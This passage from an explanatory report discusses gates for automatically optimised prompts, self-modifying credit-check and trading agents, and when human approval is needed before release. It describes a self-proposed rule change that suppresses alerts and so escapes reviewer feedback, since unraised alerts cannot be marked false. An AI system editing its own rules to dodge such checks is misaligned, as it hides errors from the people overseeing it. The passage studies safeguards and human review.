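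Strict limits can block every new prompt. Han and Kim tried a rule that rejected any prompt with a net increase in violations of any requirement. On the question set with the cut-off answers, it rejected all 21 optimised prompts. In three runs it also rejected the original prompt on a retest, because one or two results had changed by chance.

The evidence on statistical gates is mixed. *SAGE* (2026) reports regression rates of 36.5% and 42.8% on two noisy tasks under a simple "keep it if it scores better" rule. A statistical gate removed those regressions and raised the final scores. But none of the acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat the simple rule over whole runs, and one gave up 7 to 12 points of real improvement on one task.

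The tests must include cases where the system should act. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes software for credit checks that proposes changes to its own rules. One proposal was to stop treating a formal designation as grounds for an alert. The change removed 287 false alarms and added four, but the admission gate rejected it. Such a change would look good if judged by reviewers' feedback alone, because reviewers can't mark an alert as false if the system never raises it.

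### When to release without approval

No controlled study appears to have measured how human approval affects regressions from automatic prompt updates. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* compares an automatic loop with a human engineer, but it assumes that the engineer takes 2,000 cases to respond, and the result depends on that assumption.

The closest evidence comes from *AllPath* (2026), a report on a trading agent that revises its own strategies. Over 17 days in August, the agent's nightly reviews produced six proposals. The operator approved four and rejected two that had passed the automatic checks. One of these was coherent and followed the rules, but the operator disagreed with its view of the market. Six decisions by one operator can't show whether approval improved the results, but they show that a person may object to edits that pass every automatic check.

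The retailer can use the same comparison to decide when a gate is ready. At first, a person reads every delivery edit that passes the gate and records any objection. After 100 approvals in a row, the true share of objectionable edits is probably below about 3%. At one release a week, 100 reviews would take nearly two years. The retailer could finish sooner by having the optimiser propose several edits a week and reading them all, while still releasing only one.
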